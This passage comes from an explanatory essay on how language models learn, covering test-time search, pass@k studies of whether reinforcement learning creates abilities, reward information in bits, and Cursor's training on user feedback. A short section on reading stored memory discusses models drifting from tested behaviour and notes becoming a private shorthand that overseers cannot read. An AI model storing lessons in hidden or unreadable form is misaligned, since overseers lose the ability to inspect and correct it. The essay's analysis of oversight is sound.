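But these comparisons don't isolate the effect of changing the weights, because the separate attempts couldn't build on one another and the limited context cut off many of OpenEvolve's attempts before they finished. *Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test, which divides the work between two models. A small model with 8 billion weights suggests changes to an earlier solution in words, and a much stronger model, GLM-5.2, writes the program. Only the small model trains during the search.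 The researchers also ran the same system with both models frozen.

On a puzzle about packing irregular pieces tightly, the system scored 91.9 out of 100 with training and 84.9 without; the best human solution scored 89.1. On TriMul, training cut the running time only slightly, from 1,257 to 1,226 microseconds. When the small model was instead trained to write whole programs by itself, it scored 41.6 on the packing puzzle, and its TriMul program took 9,665 microseconds. Most of the performance therefore came from a capable fixed model and a good archive, while weight updates added a useful amount on the packing puzzle and little on TriMul.

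The small model's input mattered at least as much as whether the model was trained. Giving the trained version a summary of a second earlier solution cut the TriMul time to 1,167 microseconds but lowered the packing score to 82.1. Each setting has only one reported result, so luck may account for some of the differences.

These systems partly reverse the usual roles of weights and text. The updated weights are no longer needed once the search ends, and the lasting product is a program or mathematical construction that people can save and share. The commenter's reply to Soares would require a loss that reflects the model's aims, because continued training preserves developers' influence over those aims only under that condition. Gradient descent continued throughout TTT-Discover's runs, but the reward for TriMul measured only whether a program was correct and how fast it ran.

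### Reading what a model has stored

Christiano responded to worries about learning outside the weights by saying that models keep long-term information as text, which people can supervise directly. By contrast, he said, a memory optimized end to end by training might be as hard to understand as the middle layers of a neural network. Alfour imagined that a model might store information one way during training, then find a better way during use without anyone noticing, perhaps not even the model itself. Christiano said he couldn't picture a concrete case of this without end-to-end training.

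The TriMul programs give Christiano's view some support. The competition's organizers read TTT-Discover's solution and could explain why it was fast. It combined small operations to move less data to and from memory, used less precise numbers, and used a standard library for the largest multiplication. The organizers also warned that the lower precision could cause errors in full-scale use, a risk that hadn't lowered the program's score and that nobody could have found by reading the model's weights directly.

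People can read something without understanding it, however. TTT-Discover's record for the first inequality is a function made of 30,000 pieces, which anyone with a computer can check but few people would learn much from reading. Jiang and colleagues asked two models to explain a TriMul program that their system found. The model with 14 billion weights explained it correctly all three times, while the one with 8 billion added incorrect conditions to two of its three explanations. Alfour's broader fear was that a model, together with its tools and stored text, would outgrow its overseer.

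Training can also make text less readable. If developers reward a model for writing notes that help it later, they favour whatever wording works best for the model, which may be a private shorthand. This is close to the end-to-end training Christiano had in mind, even though the memory still looks like text. Developers could also reward clarity, or have a different model use the notes, but either might make the notes less useful to the model that wrote them.

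Stored lessons also complicate safety testing. According to *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), many methods of evaluating and aligning models assume a single model that doesn't change, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* raises a similar concern about research that assumes frozen weights. Even with frozen weights, a model with a growing file of notes may behave differently from the system developers tested. But an evaluator can delete one note, run the test again and see what difference the note made, which is much harder to do with a lesson stored in the weights.

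## Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or brings out existing ones

DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to solve hard mathematics problems by trial and error, with no worked solutions to imitate after pretraining. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on this model and its successor, the researchers trained a base model of 671 billion weights with GRPO, using 16 attempts at each question. Regardless of how the model reasoned, it received half of the reward for a correct final answer, which a program could check, and half for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags.

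Over 10,400 training steps, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its solutions grew much longer. The model began to check its own work and try other approaches, and at one point it suddenly started writing "wait" far more often.

These results don't show where the skill came from. DeepSeek's researchers explain in an appendix that the pretraining data included a lot of mathematics and code, so the base model had already been trained on a great deal of written reasoning. They think this allowed it to "generate plausible solution candidates", which reinforcement learning could then identify and strengthen. Some web pages in the data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Yet in the same report, the researchers credit reinforcement learning with developing strategies that nobody had taught the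 model.

If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens solutions the base model could already produce, then the skills come from records and trials select among them, much as the strong version of Christiano's claim holds. Silver and Sutton have a better case if reinforcement learning builds solutions the base model could not produce. Researchers have tried to settle the question by giving base models many more attempts.

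### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual measure is **pass@k**, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A base model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time will usually fail on a single attempt, but the probability that it succeeds at least once in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92 per cent. Reinforcement learning that raises its success rate from 1 to 80 per cent makes it far more useful, but the base model could already solve the problem.

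The ranking of two models can reverse as *k*, the number of attempts allowed per problem, grows. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 2 per cent chance of solving any problem on each attempt. The first scores 50 per cent however many attempts it gets, while the second scores 2 per cent with one attempt per problem and 99 per cent with 256.

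### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer, as it did for R1-Zero. They tested the models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. But as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the starting models generally caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

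The researchers also trained a 7-billion-weight model and tested it at several points. The table gives the percentage of competition-level mathematics problems it solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
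| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The share of new problems solved at the first attempt nearly tripled, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell by about five percentage points. On an easier test, the share solved within 256 attempts first rose from 96.2 to 97.2 per cent, then fell to 95.4.

Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each model could solve. A base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those.

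Some of these successes could be luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the problems that a model could sometimes guess without reasoning, and read the solutions to the hardest of those that remained. The base model had solved seven of these, each in less than 5 per cent of its attempts. One was ambiguous, and for five of the other six at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. The results for programming were similar to those for mathematics, and programs that pass a full set of tests are very unlikely to be lucky guesses.

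A model trained to imitate solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 stayed clearly above its base model across the whole range of *k*, unlike models trained on their own trials. In this comparison, only learning from a stronger model's solutions extended what a model could do. But R1 had been through extensive reinforcement learning, so its solutions may have passed on skills that came from trials.

### Whether the base model sets a ceiling

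Yue and colleagues concluded that, with current methods, the base model limits what its trained version can do. They suggested that better exploration, or longer interaction with an environment of the kind Silver and Sutton propose, might overcome this limit. There are several reasons not to treat it as a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

Whether a solution is within a base model's reach depends on how many attempts it is allowed. A language model gives some probability to almost any text, so with enough attempts a base model would eventually write out nearly any solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, and rely on the fact that their base models succeeded within about a thousand attempts, which is a practical number to run.

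Sampling a base model many times is useful only if something can pick out the good attempt. A programmer with reliable tests can run the model 256 times and keep a version that passes. Tutoring is different because a child can't sit through 256 explanations of fractions to find the one that makes sense. If training raises a tutoring model's success rate from 1 to 80 per cent, it has done most of what people mean by learning to teach.

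The fall in pass@256 may be a side effect of training rather than a sign that training adds nothing. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses mainly to problems that the base model rarely solves. Yue and colleagues used eight attempts per question in their own runs. If the model solves a question 1 per cent of the time, all eight attempts fail 92 per cent of the time, and GRPO then gets no training signal from them. Updates from other questions still change the same weights and can make the rare solution even rarer.

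For example, suppose training raises success on one problem from 30 to 90 per cent and lowers it on another from 1 to 0.1 per cent. The average pass@1 rises from 15.5 to 45 per cent. The average pass@256 falls from 96 to 61 per cent, because the first problem was already almost certain to be solved in 256 attempts and the second now usually goes unsolved. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) analyses this trade-off for an idealized form of the training. At large *k*, the average depends mainly on the hardest problems, so a model can improve on most problems and still score below its base model.

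If that is the cause, one remedy, proposed in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, is to train normally on problems the base model solves often enough and keep the trained model close to the base model on the others. In a test with 3,000 problems, this preserved rare solutions that ordinary GRPO lost.

Trained models sometimes solve questions that their base models did not. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, counted the questions that models started or stopped solving after reinforcement learning. Overall, the models lost more than they gained, which supports Yue and colleagues' view of current practice. But if the base model's abilities were a strict limit, there would be no gains except on questions the base model had failed by chance.

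Yue and colleagues' run was also short, at 450 steps against R1-Zero's 10,400, though the steps differ in size. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that training has two phases. Early on, the model concentrates on solutions that already work, which can narrow its range. If training continues, the model can give more probability to solutions that were once rare, and its range can grow.

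During a long run, a model can settle on a few kinds of answer and stop producing the varied attempts GRPO learns from. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes how NVIDIA researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instructions. They penalised the model for drifting from a reference copy, as GRPO normally does, but periodically replaced the copy with a recent version of the model so that it could keep changing. First-attempt scores rose by 14.7 per cent in mathematics and 54.8 per cent on logic puzzles. This shows that long training can keep improving a model, but not that the new solutions were beyond the starting model's reach. First-attempt scores can rise even when they weren't, and the starting model had already learned from R1's solutions.

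### Building new skills from known ones

Experiments with artificial tasks can test for new abilities more directly, because the researchers know what the model learned beforehand. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used functions that change strings of characters. One function might move the first digit of a number to the end, turning 12345 into 23451, and another might add three to the first digit, turning 23451 into 53451. A model can know both functions and still fail to apply one to the result of the other.

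Yuan and colleagues first taught a model the separate functions and then used reinforcement learning to train it on combinations. The model learned to handle combinations it had not seen, including chains longer than any used in that training. The skill also carried over to a different task, for which the model had learned only the separate steps. Training the model to predict the next token on the same data produced none of these results. This is evidence against the strong version of Christiano's claim, at least for this task, because the data stayed the same and only the training method changed.

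*Composition-RL* (2026) applies the idea to ordinary mathematics by joining two problems so that the answer to one becomes part of the other. The researchers tested models on chains of three problems. A model with 4 billion weights averaged 40.3 per cent when trained on separate problems and 69.4 per cent when trained on pairs. For a model with 30 billion weights, the figures were 58.5 and 78.4 per cent.

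Rewarding a model for separate skills often doesn't teach it to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with reinforcement learning on individual mathematical skills often scored above 69 per cent on each. But they mostly failed when a problem required two skills together, and scored close to zero on most problems that called for a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that practice on separate skills may not teach a model to combine them, although practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills. This is compatible with the results of Yuan and colleagues, who rewarded combinations.

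A model may also learn to reuse parts of solutions, not just to write longer ones. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied the Countdown game, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could solve problems with more numbers than they had trained on and produce expressions with unfamiliar structures. They remained weak on expressions with most of the nesting on the right, such as 20 − (12 ÷ (5 + 1)), even when these had no more levels than expressions they could manage. If the models had learned only to write longer solutions, the side of the nesting should not have mattered so much.

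Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, got the opposite result from Yue and colleagues, although they too gave the starting model many attempts. They pretrained a small model on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, so they knew everything it had seen. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the right final answer then enabled the model to solve new problems it had rarely solved before, even with far more attempts. Training on successful attempts helped at first but levelled off.

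Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying Boolean circuits, which are networks of operations such as AND and OR. After reinforcement learning, 16 attempts were enough for the model to find valid shortened solutions that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before. It could also apply the shortcuts to new variables and to a pattern that training had never required it to use.

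This is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to do things the starting model would not do even in many attempts. But in the experiments with symbols, new strategies appeared only if pretraining had organized the simple steps into procedures that reinforcement learning could shorten. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that the base model supplies weak ingredients and reinforcement learning builds them into reliable strategies.

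### What the base model must already be able to do

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the question of whether reinforcement learning creates abilities has no general answer, because it depends on what the base model can already do. Qu proposes measuring how often the model produces a complete solution and how reliably it carries out each step when told which one to take.

If a tutor already uses paper folding successfully in one lesson in fifty, it only needs to do so more often, and reinforcement learning is well suited to that. If it can fold paper and ask good questions but never does both in the same lesson, it still has to discover the better method of combining them. If it doesn't understand fractions, it will probably need some other kind of training first.

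Qu tested this on three small models with the two string functions described above. Each problem required two to four operations and used both functions. The models in the table could carry out each function almost perfectly, but they had seen different numbers of worked examples that combined the two. Qu then gave each model 150 updates of reinforcement learning, rewarding only fully correct solutions. The figures are percentages on new problems, and those after training are averages over three runs.

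| Model | Combined examples | pass@1 before → after | pass@64 before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4 → 45.2 | 18.0 → 48.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1 → 98.8 | 89.3 → 100 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 50.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 63.3 → 99.1 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 300 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 98.7 → 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
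| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 4.6 → 31.1 | 7.3 → 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 300 | 19.2 → 86.8 | 53.3 → 97.1 |

The two Qwen models had learned both functions but never produced a complete solution, so there were no successes to reinforce. A hundred examples combining the functions led to occasional successes, and reinforcement learning then improved the models' results with both one attempt and 64. Yue and colleagues, by contrast, found that training improved results with one attempt but worsened them with 64.

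Gemma seems to be an exception to the rule, since it also scored zero before training and then improved. Qu found in the training logs that, before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, even though it had solved none of the 150 test problems. Those few successes were apparently enough for training to work. A test score of zero can therefore be a poor guide to whether reinforcement learning will improve a model.

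Two other experiments fit this account. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models had to solve chains of small algebra problems. Reinforcement learning extended their skill to chains of three to five parts if they had first imitated solutions to two-part chains, but it achieved nothing without those examples. The researchers note that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' results. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models had to apply four string functions in a row. Reinforcement learning alone left them below 3 per cent. Imitating combined solutions brought them to about 40 or 48 per cent, depending on the set of functions, and reinforcement learning then raised this to about 50 or 61 per cent. The models trained only with reinforcement learning had used up to twice as many tokens as those that also imitated solutions.

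Qu's other measurement, which tests the steps separately, is harder to justify. Some models had seen 300 combined examples but had never practised the second function by itself. When asked for that function alone, they got it wrong almost every time. Yet they sometimes used it correctly inside a longer solution, and they improved with reinforcement learning. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't establish that measuring separate skills improves predictions beyond counting complete solutions.

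Partial credit can help with some of these failures, as it did on the competition problem that Clay and colleagues used. Some of the resulting solutions combined partial steps differently from the reference solution. In another version of the experiment, the researchers first trained the model to avoid the right answer. The model never recovered the full solution, but its partial credit rose steadily.

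### What changes inside a model

Scores can rise without any improvement in reasoning. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a second network to separate a model's internal activity into features, each of which tends to respond to something recognizable, such as a paragraph break. They applied the same second network at every stage of training to follow each feature over time.

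In a model with 1.5 billion weights, a short run of reinforcement learning on mathematics mainly strengthened features for arithmetic symbols, new steps and answer formatting. Features for a problem's content, such as its objects and units, weakened. Most of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

When Du and colleagues required the correct answer in the requested format, training raised the model's score from 5.0 to 17.5 per cent. When they accepted a correct answer in any format, the score rose only from 27.5 to 30.8 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. They then boosted the features that training had strengthened in the original model, without changing its weights. It scored 19.2 per cent with the format requirement and 33.3 per cent without it, about the same as the trained model. Much of the apparent improvement in mathematics therefore came from better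 presentation of answers the model could already find.

They also gave school-level word problems to a different model, which had specialized in mathematics during pretraining. They picked out 29 problems that it got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. But these problems were well within its ability, since it solved them in 23.5 per cent of single attempts on average.

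Longer training produced a gain that formatting can't explain. When Du and colleagues continued training the first model for 2,000 steps, its score with any format accepted rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent. They describe this as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning and cite *ProRL* (2025), which argues that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve. However, the 29 problems came from the other model, so they can't show whether the first model could have achieved the same gain with 64 attempts instead of longer training.

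Showing a model worked examples in its prompt can bring out abilities without further training. On the school-level problems, examples raised a base model's score from 39.6 to 74.8 per cent, while reinforcement learning raised it to 76.0. On harder problems, examples raised it from 36.0 to 45.2 per cent, while reinforcement learning raised it to 61.4. The gain from examples was nearly as large as the gain from reinforcement learning on the school-level problems, but only about a third as large on the harder ones.

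A model can sometimes improve even when its rewards don't depend on whether its answers are right. Clay and colleagues trained two models on 100 mathematics prompts with random rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B got better at mathematics, but a version of Olmo 3 fell from 86 to about 32 per cent on school-level problems. The researchers' explanation is that random rewards on a narrow set of prompts reinforce whatever a model already tends to do. This helps if its usual answers are right, and Qwen had a strong background in mathematics. A rise in a model's score is therefore weak evidence that it learned from its successes and failures, unless researchers compare it with a run that uses random rewards.

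### What new mathematics shows

In 2026, AI systems proved results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The systems can't have copied these proofs from human writing, because nobody had written them down. A proof isn't a lucky guess either if a computer has checked every step. The proofs therefore show that a system that began by learning from human text can do mathematics that no person had done.

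A proof by itself doesn't show which part of the system's history made it possible. Pretraining could have supplied the techniques, reinforcement learning could have made the model accurate and persistent enough to use them, and a long search after training could have found the right combination. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to give the base model the same problem, tools and number of attempts.

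The records set by TTT-Discover come closer, because its developers also gave the starting model 25,600 separate attempts at each problem. Those attempts beat the best human result on the Erdős problem but not on the first of the two inequalities, so at *k* = 25,600 the starting model could produce one new result but apparently not the other. But TTT-Discover could also build on its earlier solutions, which the separate attempts could not do. The starting model was also a finished product, not a base model, so the comparison can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training.

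For a long proof, it can also be unclear whether reinforcement learning has created an ability or brought out an existing one. Suppose a proof needs 200 correct steps in a row, and the base model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time. Its chance of completing the proof is 0.9²⁰⁰, or about one in 1.4 billion, so even a million attempts would almost certainly all fail. If reinforcement learning raises its accuracy to 99 per cent per step, the chance becomes 13 per cent. Training has then made the proof achievable in practice, even though the base model already got each step right most of the time.

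The calculation assumes that one mistake ruins the proof. A model that notices and repairs its errors, as R1-Zero learned to do more often, could complete the proof with lower accuracy per step. The calculation also assumes that the base model is already fairly likely to produce each step. If one step needs an idea that the base model would propose once in a billion attempts, accuracy on the other 199 steps will not be enough. Training would need some way to make that idea more likely before any attempt using it has succeeded.

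## How much signal real tasks give

A pass-or-fail reward answers one yes-or-no question about an episode, and information theory limits how much that answer can teach. The unit is the **bit**. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit if both answers were equally likely beforehand. More generally, an outcome with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so surprising results carry more than expected ones. If a model succeeds with probability *s*, the average information in its reward is

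−*s* log₂ *s* − (1 − *s*) log₂(1 − *s*)

A pass-or-fail verdict gives the most information on average, 1 bit, when the success rate is 50 per cent. At 10 per cent, a success gives 3.32 bits and a failure 0.15, for an average of 0.47. At 1 per cent, the average is 0.08. At a given success rate, the length of the episode makes no difference, so an agent that works for a month gets no more information from the verdict than a model that answers in one word.

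If a tutor knows that exactly one of ten techniques works for a child but has no idea which, identifying it takes log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits of information. A colleague who names the right technique, such as folding paper, supplies all 3.32 bits, while trying one at random supplies 0.47 bits on average.

### The comparison with pretraining

Pretraining provides far more training signal than trial and error on tasks because it computes a loss on every token. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compared the two kinds of training in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Once pretraining is well under way, the model can predict the next token fairly well from the earlier text, and Ord estimates that about 3 bits per token are left to learn.

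DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens for each AIME problem, and a later version wrote about 23,000. A 10,000-token episode with a pass-or-fail reward supplies at most 0.0001 bits per token, one thirty-thousandth of Ord's figure for pretraining. An agent on a long software task might write a million tokens before its work is graded, which would lower the maximum to about one three-millionth of Ord's figure.

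The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a related argument in 2025 about low success rates. If an untrained model has to complete "The sky is" by choosing among 100,000 tokens, a text that continues with "blue" supplies 16.6 bits. A reward for one random guess supplies about 0.0002 bits on average, because the guess is almost certainly wrong and a wrong guess rules out only one token. The gap depends on the number of possible answers. If there were only two, a wrong guess would reveal the right answer.

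Ord presents the figures as upper limits on what a model could learn. Partial credit and written feedback can raise the limit for reinforcement learning. Much of the information in pretraining data is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

Ord expects the shortage of information to make models narrower. Pretraining on everything people write about gave models many abilities their developers hadn't planned, while reinforcement learning mostly improves performance on the tasks developers choose. When Klissarov and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning as a comparison, training on mathematics hardly changed the model's scores in other subjects, which fits Ord's expectation.

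In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models that reinforcement learning typically needs 10,000 times as much computing to match the gain from 100 times as much computing while a model is in use. Epoch AI objects in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that there is little data on this.

### What a few bits can do

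Reinforcement learning made R1-Zero far better at competition mathematics, although the bit count alone would suggest that it should hardly work. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) suggests that the few bits have a large effect because they are all about the task. Most of pretraining's bits concern something else, such as which of two synonyms a writer chose, and the resulting updates drown out the useful ones. This explanation depends on the essay's stated assumption that the reward measures the right thing.

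Part of the essay's evidence is that training a model on its own successful attempts works less well than a policy gradient, even though the former computes a loss on every token. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the only outside information in a model's own solution to a mathematics problem is that the solution passed. The tokens themselves add no information about the task, so the result can't show how useful the bits of information in other people's writing are.

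Better evidence comes from restricting how much of the model can change. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) tested low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. A model stores its weights in large grids, and a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers. The smallest form of LoRA trains one column and one row, 8,192 numbers in all, and multiplies them to produce a change to the whole grid.

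For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, this left about 3 million numbers to train. On mathematics problems, training only these numbers with reinforcement learning worked as well as training all the weights. The researchers had expected this because the rewards from about 10,000 problems, with 32 attempts at each, contained at most 320,000 bits, which 3 million numbers can easily hold. In ordinary training on text, small additions of this kind ran out of capacity when the dataset was large.

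By the same arithmetic, R1-Zero's whole training run of 5.3 million episodes provided at most 5.3 million bits, or about two thirds of a megabyte, about whether its answers were correct. By Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token, the 15.1 trillion tokens used to pretrain the largest K2 model offered about 45 trillion bits.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) took the restriction much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. In one experiment they trained only 13 numbers (26 bytes) by trial and error, each controlling a fixed pattern of changes across the network. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights then scored 91 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Training the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions gave 83 per cent, and imitation needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match that 91 per cent.

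The paper gives the untrained model's GSM8K score as 76 per cent in the text and 88.2 per cent in a table, so it is unclear how much the 13 numbers added. Their effect is clearer on the harder tests.

| Numbers trained | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6 | 3.3 | 30.0 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 54.5 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 57.5 | 53.2 |
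| All 7.6 billion | 78.2 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 55.2 |

Training thirteen numbers therefore gave about two thirds of the average gain from training all the weights. Those numbers take up 26 bytes, which is too little to hold a method for solving competition problems, so the method must already have been in the model. Morris and colleagues suggest that training may change only the style of the answers, for example by making them longer. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, perhaps because Qwen's pretraining included similar problems. All the tests were in mathematics.

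These results help explain the puzzle about R1-Zero, but they somewhat weaken the idea that trials build new skills. A few bits are enough when the base model is already close to the desired behaviour, and much of the evidence that reinforcement learning brings out existing abilities comes from such cases. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* similarly concludes that reinforcement learning can move the weights only a short way, though very precisely, so developers first train the model on text that resembles the behaviour they want.

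The bit count also omits information that the model gets from the world during an episode. In a mathematics problem, only the reward comes from outside the model. A model that searches the web may also repeat facts from the pages it reads, and a few bits of reward can then determine whether training reinforces a sentence that contains many more bits.

### Tasks that developers can repeat

The number of bits per trial matters less if it is easy to run many trials. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel asks why AI has been slow to learn to operate ordinary software, even though the results are easy to check. For example, an item either got ordered or it didn't. Patel argues that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel from an identical starting point.

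Coding tasks meet this condition. A developer can copy a software project a thousand times and set an agent to work on each copy. But a thousand agents can't practise the same purchase on Amazon, because the company would detect and block them. Developers can build imitations of popular websites and applications instead. This takes a lot of labour, although Patel expects it to take less as AI systems learn to build the imitations themselves.

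Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, turns real work into repeatable tasks. An agent receives a real codebase with many tests and deletes a feature while keeping the rest working. The model in training must then rebuild the feature, and the tests determine its reward. Cursor trained its coding agent Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many artificial tasks as it used for Composer 2.

No such copy exists for other skills, such as Patel's examples of building a business, winning a court case and getting a candidate elected. The result may take years, and nobody can rerun an election repeatedly with small changes to find out which decision won it. Conditions also change in the meantime, so a lesson from one attempt may not apply to the next.

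Tutoring falls in between. A child can come to understand fractions for the first time only once, so a developer who wants ten first lessons needs ten children. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, but if each attempt involves a different child, a difference in results may come from the children rather than the teaching. Suppose teaching with paper folding works for 60 per cent of children and teaching with pizza slices works for 40 per cent. A developer would need to try each method on about 50 children before the expected gap was twice its standard error. A simulator could supply the attempts in minutes, but only if it already modelled how children respond.

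In response to this problem, according to Patel, AI companies are betting that practice on millions of repeatable tasks will teach a model the general skill of making progress on unfamiliar ones, and that the model can then learn the details of a job within its context. Patel thinks it's an open question whether this will work, and his evidence against it is slight. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told him that a model trained on short contexts may do worse when it has to use long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skills from short tasks may not carry over to long ones, but says he may be reading too much into it.

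### Returning experience to the weights

A model in use encounters situations missing from its training. These show what people want it for, how a particular company works and which mistakes it tends to make. Patel estimates that between 30 and 50 per cent of an AI company's computing power goes to running models for users, and complains that almost none of this use improves the models. He compares today's models to a "genius grad student who has never been allowed to take an internship".

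Keeping all this experience in the context would take too much memory. Patel calculates that a Llama model with 70 billion weights stores 320 kilobytes for every token in its context, so a million tokens would take 320 gigabytes. Pretraining compresses text to about 0.075 bits of weight storage per token, or one 35-millionth as much. Patel argues that this compression is useful because it keeps general lessons and drops most details.

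Models learn slowly through weight updates, and one user produces little data. According to Patel, the systems that have successfully learned from use so far have therefore learned one thing from all their users' combined data.

One proposed solution is on-policy self-distillation, which resembles the method Song and colleagues used to train the content of critiques into a model. After a long session, the model's context contains what it has found out. The developer has the same model attempt the task without that context and trains it to give each token the probability it would have had with the context. If the model, acting as a tutor, starts with paper folding 90 per cent of the time with the context and 10 per cent of the time without it, training raises the 10 per cent towards 90. This method needs no score for the outcome and gets a signal from every token.

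The world then affects the weights through the experienced version's context. This route is longer than the one Christiano described, but it still ends in a loss. Its weakness is that the loss measures agreement with the experienced version, even when that version is wrong. After one success with pizza slices, the earlier calculation gave only a 43 per cent chance that they were the best explanation. If a model had jumped to the wrong conclusion, it would pass that conclusion on to every later session, and deleting a note wouldn't remove it from the weights.

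Patel imagines a partial safeguard in which the model is updated only if the user gives its week of work a thumbs up. This would screen out bad weeks, but not a mistaken belief that did no harm during a good week.

Patel calls a more speculative idea dreaming: the model would build simulations of situations it has met and practise in them. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, could probably beat a human novice at an unfamiliar Atari game after two hours of real play, because it also played many imagined games. Patel points out that a workplace is far harder to simulate than a game.

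### Suggestions that users accept or reject

Cursor has trained models on users' responses since at least 2025. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the user accepts by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company turned this into a reward. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing it is

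0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model's expected reward is therefore highest when it makes a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. Developers don't have to supply an estimate of that chance, because the policy gradient favours showing suggestions in situations where users tend to accept them.

A policy gradient needs attempts from the current version of the model, so Cursor released new versions throughout the day. Each cycle of release and data collection took one and a half to two hours. The model handled more than 400 million requests a day. Even if only a tenth of them led to a visible suggestion, users would have accepted or rejected 40 million suggestions a day, compared with 5.3 million episodes in R1-Zero's whole run. Cursor couldn't repeat the same situation, but it had enough different situations to average out the noise.

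The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 per cent (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Training seems mainly to have taught the model when to show nothing. That helps users who are trying to concentrate, but it is little evidence about whether such training can teach a model to write better code.

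Cursor later applied the method to Composer, which carries out whole tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al., 2026) argues that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. Cursor therefore collects billions of tokens of real interactions, derives rewards from what users do next, updates the weights and tests the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

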